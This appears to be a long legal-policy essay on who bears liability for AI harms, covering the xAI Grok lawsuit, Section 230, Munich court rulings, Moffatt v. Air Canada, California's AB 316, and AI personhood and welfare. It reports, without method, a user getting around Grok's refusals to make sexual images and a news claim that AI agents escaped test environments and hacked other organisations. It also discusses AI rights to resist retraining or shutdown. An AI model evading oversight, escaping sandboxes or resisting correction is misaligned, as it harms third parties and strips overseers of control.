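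xAI does not deny that Grok can make such images. It says that Grok refused at first and that the man persisted until he got around its safeguards. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* observes that this account "relocates responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard". It also sits uneasily with the claim that Grok is neutral. If Grok refused, xAI must have decided which pictures it should not make and tried to enforce that decision. This makes the company look more careful, but less like a manufacturer of pens.

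xAI says that during 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports of suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing victims, says the center found 90% of xAI's reports useless to the police because they lacked information about the users. Each side has an interest in its own figures. But a company that has suspended more than 50,000 accounts can hardly argue that this kind of misuse took it by surprise.

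Victims are suing xAI at the same time. In July new plaintiffs joined a class action alleging that xAI's image models were used to make sexual images of children (Michigan Public (2026)). A federal judge in California later refused to pause a separate proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes, or to move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. That ruling concerned only where and when the case should go ahead.

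### Neutral tools under Section 230

The term "neutral tool" has a specific use in American internet law. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop. Courts must therefore distinguish between developing content and giving other people the means to post it.

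A federal appeals court explained how to do this in 2008, in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. The website matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and what they would accept in a housemate. Fair-housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination. The site also had a blank comment box, in which some users wrote discriminatory remarks of their own.

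In the case against Roommates.com, the court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The company had written the questions and required people to answer them, so Section 230 did not protect it from claims about those questions. Section 230 did protect it from claims about the comments, because it had merely supplied the comment box and users decided what to write there. The court used the term "neutral tools" for services that people can use equally for lawful and unlawful purposes.

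If a court put Grok in the same category as the comment box, xAI could get many of the victims' claims dismissed at the outset. It would probably not have to hand over internal documents about its safeguards, prove that the misuse was unforeseeable or show that its design was reasonable. Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. Its protection also does not directly help xAI in the suit against its own user, where xAI is the one making the claims. But the phrase "neutral tool" describes Grok as xAI would want a court to see it in the victims' cases.

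Grok does not fit the category well because it generates the picture that may be unlawful, whereas the comment box displayed what a user had typed. xAI could answer that the same software makes lawful pictures for other people, and that the unlawful purpose comes entirely from the user. That would be a respectable argument if the test were about purpose, but the test in *Roommates.com* is who contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

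Developers also risk undermining this defence when they make the free-speech argument that Character Technologies tried. If a chatbot's output is the company's own protected speech, the company can hardly describe it as information that someone else provided. In 2024 another federal appeals court used similar reasoning when it held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression.

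### Advertisements that Meta's AI helped to write

In two cases against Meta, federal judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco had to decide how far the neutral-tools idea extends to generative AI. Both cases concerned fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. He ruled on both on 24 March 2026 and reached opposite results.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative software. An advertiser gives this software a message, and it generates more text and images that seem likely to be effective. Judge Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced the false claims without the fraudsters' input, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs objected that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent endorsements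 that scammers had written themselves. Seeborg found that those algorithms were neutral tools and dismissed the case.

The law professor Eric Goldman discusses both decisions in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. He suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model generates, as opposed to text it copies from a user or another source. On that reading, most chatbots would lose the protection for most of what they produce. But *Bouck* is a ruling by one trial judge, who assumed for the time being that the investors' allegations were true, and other judges do not have to follow it.

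Meta had also argued that software reviewed its advertisements, so no employee had noticed the obvious signs of fraud. Seeborg called this argument "confounding". He reasoned that Meta had chosen to have software check the advertisements and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. Goldman thinks the judge skipped a difficult question about when a company knows what its machines have processed.

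A company that loses its Section 230 defence still has its other defences, and Meta won *Bouck* on one of them. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta itself helped to make false statements, which turned their case into one about false statements in the sale of securities. A federal statute bars class actions of that kind under state law, and Seeborg dismissed the case on this ground on 11 June. Another judge relied on the same statute in July when ruling against the plaintiffs in two similar cases. The company in *Roommates.com* also won in the end, because the appeals court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

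### Two Munich judgments on who controls the output

European courts do not apply Section 230, and a regional court in Munich has examined more directly whether users are responsible for what an AI generates. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. ChatGPT returned text close enough to the originals to infringe copyright.

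OpenAI argued that the user was responsible because the lyrics would not have appeared without a user's prompt. The court disagreed on 11 November 2025. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this", it said in a statement that Euronews (2025) translated.

In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I based its reasoning on who controlled the copying. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models, trained them on the lyrics and kept them running. The prompts specified none of the words in the output. The court held that a person who merely triggers the copying with such a prompt does not make the copy.

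The court also rejected a comparison with internet radio recorders, which German law treats as equipment that the user operates to make a private copy. It wrote that OpenAI's models are not recording devices. But it accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output, so its ruling does not make developers responsible for everything their models generate.

The judgment followed a full hearing at first instance. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to disclose its related earnings, and held it liable for damages yet to be determined. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. On 31 July the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, which had also attributed the outputs to the claimant's prompts (CMS).

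On 28 May 2026 another panel of the Munich court ruled against Google. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's own autocomplete suggested, the overview stated that there were signs of fraud. It linked the publishers to other companies' alleged misconduct, although none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

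In LG München I (2026), Google argued that its AI overview only presented other people's information, and that sensible users know to check the links. On this argument, users who are misled are at fault for not checking. The court answered that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google offers the AI and it alone can influence the algorithms. A publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It also denied Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that only host other people's content.

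Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood. German courts have generally required search engines to act only once someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. The ruling is an interim injunction, however, and the publishers received no damages. They did not have to prove that Google was at fault, which most claims for compensation require. The ruling was not yet final, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the company maintains AI Overviews "reflect" information already on the web.

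### Users who defeat the safeguards

Developers have a much better case when a user deliberately gets past their safeguards. Knife makers aren't expected to compensate stabbing victims, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who taped television programmes, because its video recorders had substantial lawful uses. If developers had to pay for every crime committed with a general-purpose model, they would probably refuse many harmless requests and watch their users more closely. If xAI's account is right, the man it sued knew the rules, saw Grok refuse and kept trying, so the Munich court's exception for users who provoke an output seems to fit his conduct.

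Developers expect people to try to get around safeguards, even if a particular trick may surprise them, and many hire specialists to attempt it before a model's release. This does not automatically make them liable, since knife makers also foresee stabbings. A court would still have to ask whether the developer could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. On that question the comparison with a knife works against the developer, because nobody can make a knife that cuts meat but not people, whereas an image generator can refuse to sexualise photographs of real people and remain useful for almost everything else.

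Control over the output, the test in the Munich judgments, works well for lyrics and false statements, where the output itself does the damage. It would not settle a case like *Raine*, where the parents must also prove that ChatGPT's responses contributed to their teenage son's death. OpenAI plainly had more control than he did over those responses, but a court could hold the company fully responsible for every word and still find that the family had not proved causation.

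What a company knows about a particular user may matter more than either test. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The issue is again foreseeability, but of one person's actions instead of those of users in general.

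A woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her has tried to block the misuse defence. Her first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is for negligent entrustment, an old rule that applies, for example, to someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be drunk. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. Her lawyer, who also represents the Raine family, said the company had refused to act for months. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, but did not decide who was liable.

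Her claim accepts that ChatGPT is a tool and that the man misused it. If she can also prove that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that he was dangerous, pointing to his misuse will not help the company, because the misuse is part of what she has to prove.

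## The opposite defence that the machine acted on its own

A company can also try to escape blame by arguing that its AI is more than a tool. In negligence law, a careless defendant may owe nothing if an independent cause intervened between the carelessness and the injury. If a farmer leaves a gate open and a stranger drives the cattle onto a motorway, the farmer may say that the stranger caused the resulting crash. A company could likewise argue that its AI system chose what to do without being told to, so no human caused the harm.

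When a company argues that its machine acted on its own, the tool framing helps the injured, which is the best reply to the charge that this framing protects developers from liability. A tool cannot share the blame, so a court that regards AI as one has to look for the people who made or used it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier reaches the same result by treating AI as an agent. His *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company answers for the contracts its human agents sign. He asks why businesses would hire writers, lawyers or doctors if they could use cheaper software and escape liability by blaming it for mistakes.

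### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a refund of the difference within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

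Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

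Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page, but it did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check each part against the rest. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

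The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase, though people often quote them as Air Canada's own, as Schneier does. The argument he recorded covered human representatives as well as chatbots, and the airline gave no reasons for it. An employee, not necessarily a lawyer, represented the company. Air Canada may have had no theory about autonomous machines, only a clumsy general denial. The decision does not bind other courts. It shows how badly an adjudicator can react to the argument, but it is weak evidence that companies are keen to make it.

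### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to civil suits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They keep every other defence, and may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or evidence that another person or entity shares the fault. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

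Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, wrote the bill, and the Organization for Social Media Safety and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego sponsored it. The institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter asking the governor to sign the bill, points out that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a plaintiff who lost to this defence would have nobody to collect from. The letter compares AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

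The legislature's staff relied on the tool framing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". On this view, a court only has to decide which humans, or which of their companies, should pay.

The industry's objections narrowed as the bill advanced. In the spring TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, warned that the bill might impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. Committee staff replied that it did not change the basis for liability. By the June hearing, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had written a joint letter, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), saying they understood the intent to stop defendants from absolving themselves by claiming that an AI had acted autonomously.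 They worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other parties.

On 2 September 2025 the Senate added the clause that preserves this evidence. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the change had removed the opposition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed the two main business groups as opponents on 3 September, but staff had last checked the list on the day of the amendment. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). So the two groups were not defending a right to blame the machine in their joint letter.

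The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defence that the machine acted on its own, and the one attempt they described was Air Canada's. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for the final vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive" and notes that companies sued over AI had relied instead on free speech, Section 230 and the plaintiff's failure to prove the elements of the claim.

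In an example from the same analysis, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the pedestrian can win by showing flaws in the design or testing, whatever the AI "decided". But the company may still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour. The analysis describes the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

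A good lawyer can therefore make much of the same argument by pleading that the company could not have foreseen the accident. The plaintiff still gains something, because the company then has to defend its own testing, when it might otherwise have simply blamed the machine and hoped the jury would not look beyond it.

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations, although no human had told them to. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned AI companies in September that human operators, not the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI.

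Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that liability under consumer protection law extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not cover those actions. Such laws generally require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and perhaps nobody did if an agent broke into a network unprompted. AB 316 covers only civil suits, so it would not stop a company from arguing in a criminal court that the machine acted on its own.

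### Electronic persons as liability shields

The defence would be much stronger if AI systems really were separate legal entities. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics asking the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members were worried about victims, because as robots learned from experience it might become impossible to trace an injury to any human's fault. Parliament also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

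More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They wrote that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personhood suited a robot. A status modelled on human beings would give the robot human rights, while one modelled on companies would require people behind the robot to represent and direct it, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, told Politico that the idea was a way for manufacturers to avoid responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

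The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already set out the case against electronic personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, since personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can give to whatever they choose, but they object to the consequences. A business could assign its riskiest work to an electronic person, which would then be liable in place of the business when something went wrong. The electronic person might own nothing, and it is hard to see how a court could punish it.

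Companies pose a similar danger, but a court can sometimes set aside a company's separate legal personality and make the people behind it pay. Bryson and her colleagues point to a case where this failed. The International Tin Council, a body that governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. English courts held that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not recover the money from the member states.

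People who favour a limited form of personhood answer that the law can require an electronic person to have money. In 1992 Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee. He suggested that it could be insured, in reply to the objection that it could not compensate anyone. In the invented wedding case, $700,000 of compulsory cover would have allowed the injured guest to collect everything. If one such agent in 1,000 caused a claim of that size each year, annual cover would cost about $700 per agent before the insurer's expenses. A discount for safer agents would give whoever paid the premium a reason to build or choose them.

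Insurance deals with the empty bank account, but only up to the policy's limit. A harm of $10,000,000 would still exhaust the policy and leave the developer's own assets untouched. Insurance also gives no reason to make the AI a legal person. Legislatures require car owners to carry insurance without making the car a defendant, and they could require the same of AI developers and deployers. Personhood looks most useful when an agent's owner has vanished or cannot be identified, but someone would still have had to pay the premium, and an owner who planned to disappear is unlikely to have paid it. Laws that bar AI from being a legal person, as Ohio's House Bill 469 would, rule out insured AI persons as well as those with no assets.

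### Whom people blame

The way people talk about AI may be enough to shift blame onto it, even without legal personhood. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like wording blurs responsibility. A policy stating that "AI makes a decision" fails to separate the software's output from somebody's choice to act on it. People also chose the training data, the objectives, the threshold for acting and the setting. Brookings recommends that statutes reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal effects, and use verbs such as "score" or "rank" for the software. It also recommends that lawmakers name the parties, for example by writing that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm with defined thresholds, rather than that AI verifies identity.

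Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, suspect a motive behind human-like language about chatbots. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, they call it "a convenient rhetorical tactic" for companies that want to distance themselves from the harm their products cause. They want people to speak of chatbots as products. These critics of the industry are therefore asking for the tool framing, in the sense of a manufactured thing, and accusing companies of avoiding it.

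Neither piece measures whether the wording changes whom people blame. A few experiments come closer, with mixed results. *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys about a military dilemma. An AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow an attack. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51% about the drone. So the description affects whether people see a machine as something they can judge, but this does not show that they blame the humans around it less.

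In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo tested whether making an AI seem human shifts blame from the company to the AI, using scenarios based on real incidents, such as software that gave photographs racist labels. Participants blamed an AI more when its description included human details such as a name, an age and a hobby. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

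That difference matters in court because jurors applying comparative fault assign percentages of blame that must add up to 100. This puts them in much the same position as the participants whose answers favoured the company. A court can avoid the problem by leaving the machine off the list of choices, and AB 316 makes it harder for a defendant to suggest adding it.

The experiment that compares the two descriptions most directly suggests that this defence could hurt developers. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues based their study on a portrait made with AI that had sold at Christie's for $432,500. They described the software to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Participants who read the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist who had used the software and more to the technologists who had built it. If jurors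 reacted the same way, a developer would be better off calling its product a tool, because more of the blame would fall on the user.

All of these participants answered questions about hypothetical cases, whereas jurors would hear days of evidence from both sides. Still, the results count against a simple rule that human-like language protects developers. Such language seems to shift blame towards the machine, but whether this reduces the blame on the developer or on the user depends on who else is in the scenario and how the researcher asks the question.

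Killoran and Park (2026) think, in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, that people who blame an AI are mistaken about responsibility but may still reveal what went wrong. Someone who complains that they couldn't change the system's decision is probably describing an organisation that took its staff out of the process. Someone who doesn't know how the system reached its answer may be pointing to a failure of transparency. An investigator can trace either complaint back to the people who made those choices.

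### Blaming the user or blaming the machine

A developer can shift blame to the user with the misuse defence or to the machine with the autonomy defence. The two defences rest on opposite accounts of the system, since the first requires that the user controlled it and the second that nobody did.

The account that suits a company depends largely on whether it can plausibly blame a human. OpenAI and xAI could point to users who had broken their terms. Air Canada's customer had only asked a question, and when an agent breaks out of a laboratory's test environment, there may be no outside user. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit in which the company could point to its own staff. Families of patients allege that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that it was wrong 90% of the time. The plaintiffs stress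 how much the machine decided. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and insists that the algorithm was only a tool to guide human reviewers, who made every coverage decision.

The same official can use the tool framing for or against a developer. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing software could produce fake reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because other people might use a multipurpose tool to deceive. Ferguson now chairs the agency, and gave the warning about rogue AI as chair. His two positions are consistent, since in both he looks for the human in charge of the tool. That approach spares a developer whose customers may misuse its product, but exposes a developer that runs its own agents to liability.

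On the record so far, companies have blamed users far more often than machines. The only known attempt at the autonomy defence is one small-claims case, which may not be a true example. This supports the critics' view that companies have more to gain financially from calling AI a tool. The defenders could still be right, because agents that act without instructions are new and companies will be increasingly tempted to blame them.

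Insisting that AI is only a tool stops a company from blaming the machine but still lets it blame other people, such as the user. AB 316 has the same limit, since it expressly preserves arguments about other people's fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive comes closer to blocking both defences where a defective product injures someone, since neither a third party's carelessness nor the absence of a human decision excuses the manufacturer.

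## Whether the tool framing holds off rights claims for AI

If some AI systems are moral patients, people can harm them, and the companies that build and run them would do most of the harm. The tool framing would spare those companies any claims on the systems' behalf, but such claims are still a remote threat. No court has granted an AI legal personhood, as Kalantry (2025) notes in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and no prominent politician has proposed giving AI systems rights.

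### What a developer could lose

AI companies routinely do things to their models that nobody may do to a person. They start thousands of extra copies of a model when demand rises and stop them when it falls. If each running copy had interests, stopping one might wrong it. Companies also delete or withdraw old models to free their computers for new ones. They retrain models, without asking them, to change how the models behave and what they seem to prefer. They also keep all the revenue from the models. If a developer took in $10 billion a year from one model, and a law made it set aside a tenth of that for the model's benefit, the developer would lose $1 billion a year, which could easily be its whole profit.

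Recognizing AI systems as moral patients would not by itself bring all this about. Most people accept that pigs are moral patients, and many countries forbid cruelty to them, but farmers still own, breed, sell and slaughter them. If AI models had the same protections as pigs, a developer could still copy and delete them and would owe them no wages. It would mainly have to stop making them suffer without good reason. That might rule out some training methods and some of the tests in which researchers threaten or abuse a model to see how it reacts. The large losses would arise only if the law treated AI systems more like human workers.

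A company could have reasons other than profit to oppose giving AI systems a right to refuse retraining or shutdown. These are the main ways to correct a model that behaves dangerously, so they also protect the public.

### The case for taking AI welfare seriously

In a 2025 reply to Suleyman's essay on seemingly conscious AI, Mowshowitz argued that many people deny AI consciousness because it would be highly inconvenient for what nearly everyone wants to do with AI. One of his examples was Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who had objected that attributing human emotions to chatbots leads to fear of AI. That objection gives people a reason to hope chatbots have no emotions, but no evidence that they lack them. Mowshowitz also complained about people who want AI to be conscious, and said he was confused himself about whether it is.

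Mowshowitz's inference is a good reason to discount what developers say about their own models, but it doesn't raise the probability that the models feel anything, which would take an argument about the systems themselves.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, makes the best-known case for AI companies to start preparing now for the possibility that their systems matter morally. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", meaning roughly that they pursue goals through the right kinds of mental states and processes. Either property might be enough to make a system a moral patient. The paper does not claim that any AI system is conscious or definitely will be, but argues that a realistic chance that something matters morally is enough reason for those responsible for it to take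 reasonable precautions. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. It also warns against the opposite mistake of caring for systems that do not matter.

Three steps in this argument are open to challenge. First, it assumes that the right computation could make a machine conscious. Anil Seth, whose remark about simulated storms Suleyman borrowed, doubts this. Second, the case based on agency also assumes that something that feels nothing can still have interests, which many philosophers reject. Third, people who accept both assumptions may still disagree about how likely moral status must be to call for precautions, though a one-in-a-million chance presumably calls for none.

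On the first point, the paper could draw on a 2023 study by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others, who turned leading scientific theories of consciousness into a checklist of features that engineers could build. They found little evidence that the systems of the time were conscious, but no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features. The checklist assumes that computation can produce consciousness, and if that is wrong, having the features would not make a system more likely to be conscious.

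Later work has brought the question little closer to an answer. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The respondents know how to build AI systems but aren't necessarily experts on consciousness. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported finding structures inside a model that resemble representations of emotions and affect what it does. They cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Even a thermostat has an internal reading that affects what it does. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review essay and runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

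### The charge that consciousness is good marketing

Other critics think developers profit from the belief that AI is conscious. Quillette's *Tech Wants You to Believe that AI Is Conscious* defines "consciousness-washing" as using speculation about AI sentience to reshape public opinion, pre-empt regulation and play on people's emotions in the industry's favour.

A company could profit from suggesting that its AI might have a mind. Such a product sounds more advanced than a very good autocomplete, which appeals to investors, and people may return more often to a chatbot they think cares about them. The suggestion could also help the company with regulation, though less directly. A company that publicly worries about its model's feelings looks conscientious, so legislators might trust it to regulate itself. In time, it might object to an order to inspect, alter or delete a model on the ground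 that this would hurt the model. It could also blame the model for accidents, as in the autonomy defence.

Most of Quillette's evidence concerns Anthropic. The company created a post for an AI welfare researcher and later published a statement calling AI welfare an open question. The statement linked to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which Anthropic had partly funded and its welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, had helped to write. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models had a chapter on their welfare, and employees called an internal description of Claude's character the "soul doc". The essay also objects to a line in which Eleos AI Research, the non-profit that published the paper, expected interviews with models to become more useful as the models grew more "self-aware". The word begs the question if it means having experiences, but researchers also use it harmlessly for a system's ability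 to report accurately on its own workings.

The financial tie is a fair reason to read the paper carefully, though its conclusions are cautious and anyone can check its reasoning. There is no evidence that the talk led to any sales or delayed any regulation. AI companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such talk. They earn much of their money from businesses that want large amounts of work done quickly and without breaks, and few of those customers would welcome a suggestion that the AI doing the work might be suffering.

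So a developer can benefit both from denying that its models are conscious and from hinting that they are, and a critic can attribute either position to self-interest. The companies' conduct is better evidence than their statements, particularly where it costs them money.

### Anthropic's constitution and what it costs

Anthropic is the obvious test, because it sells Claude but describes its moral status as "deeply uncertain". In January 2026 it published an 84-page constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, and it also uses the document in training. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it cares about Claude's well-being and doesn't want to favour the answer most convenient for itself. It concedes that Claude isn't paid, can't quit and doesn't consent as a person would, and that this raises serious ethical concerns if Claude is a moral patient. It also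 apologises for any unnecessary harm it may be causing Claude, and says that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science keep it from doing better.

Anthropic's practical commitments to its models are modest. It has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it releases for as long as the company exists, barring extreme cases. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but one with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would fill two terabytes. Storing it would cost about $550 a year at a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month. Some Claude models can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, though the user can start another. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. It set up a blog for Claude Opus 3 after the model's interview included a request for somewhere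 to publish its musings.

Running a retired model for the public costs much more than storing one, since it ties up computers that could serve newer models. Anthropic has kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, which is probably the most expensive item on the list. But Opus 3 had devoted fans, and about 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for another retired Claude model, so the gesture also pleased customers.

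Anthropic has mostly given up one of the four freedoms a developer could lose if AI had rights, the freedom to delete its models. It still copies Claude, retrains it and sells its work. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not resist when Anthropic corrects it or shuts it down.

One would expect easy, visible gestures from a marketing campaign. A sincere company that thought Claude's consciousness possible but unlikely would probably start with them too, and Long, Sebo and their colleagues asked for little more. Sincerity would be the better explanation if Anthropic gave up something valuable for Claude's sake, such as an effective training method that seemed to distress Claude. No such sacrifice is publicly known.

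Anthropic's constitution allows that Claude may be more than a tool, and that admission may end up costing the company the most. If a court or legislature ever took up AI rights, opposing lawyers would quote the constitution against Anthropic. A company concerned only with holding off such claims would have done better to call Claude a tool and say nothing more.

### What companies train models to say about themselves

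Developers have trained models to deny having feelings, and some have documented it. In 2022 Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a chatbot called Sparrow that had to follow 23 rules. One rule forbade it to claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. People tried to get Sparrow to break the rules and marked the replies in which it did. The researchers used these judgments to train a second model to spot violations, and then trained Sparrow to avoid them.

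Anthropic used a similar rule in 2023, in its first and much shorter constitution for Claude. A model compared two answers and chose the one that better fitted a written principle, and developers trained the system on those choices. One principle, adapted from DeepMind's rules, favoured the answer least likely to imply that the model had feelings. By 2026 Anthropic had changed its position, and its new constitution rejects training Claude to deny confidently that it is a moral patient, because the evidence does not support such confidence.

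In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI also tells them not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious, and to acknowledge, if pressed, that the matter is debated. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, admitted in June 2025 that the models did not yet follow this policy and often just answered "no".

None of this proves that companies wanted to suppress claims to rights. DeepMind's rule was one of several meant to stop people from mistaking the chatbot for a human, and Suleyman gives the same reason, among others, for wanting models that claim no feelings. But if a developer can train a model to deny having feelings, or to say that it isn't sure, the model's answer mostly reflects that training and is poor evidence of whether it has feelings. This applies to Claude's professed uncertainty too, and Anthropic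 says in Claude's constitution that it does not treat Claude's reports as evidence of consciousness.

### State laws against AI personhood

Four American states have written part of the tool framing into law, and legislators in at least five others have tried.

| State | Bill | Denies personhood to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | AI, environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
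| North Dakota | HB 1361 | A list like Idaho's | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | HB 249 | AI, animals, plants, land, weather and others | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 / HB 849 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware, machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | AI | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
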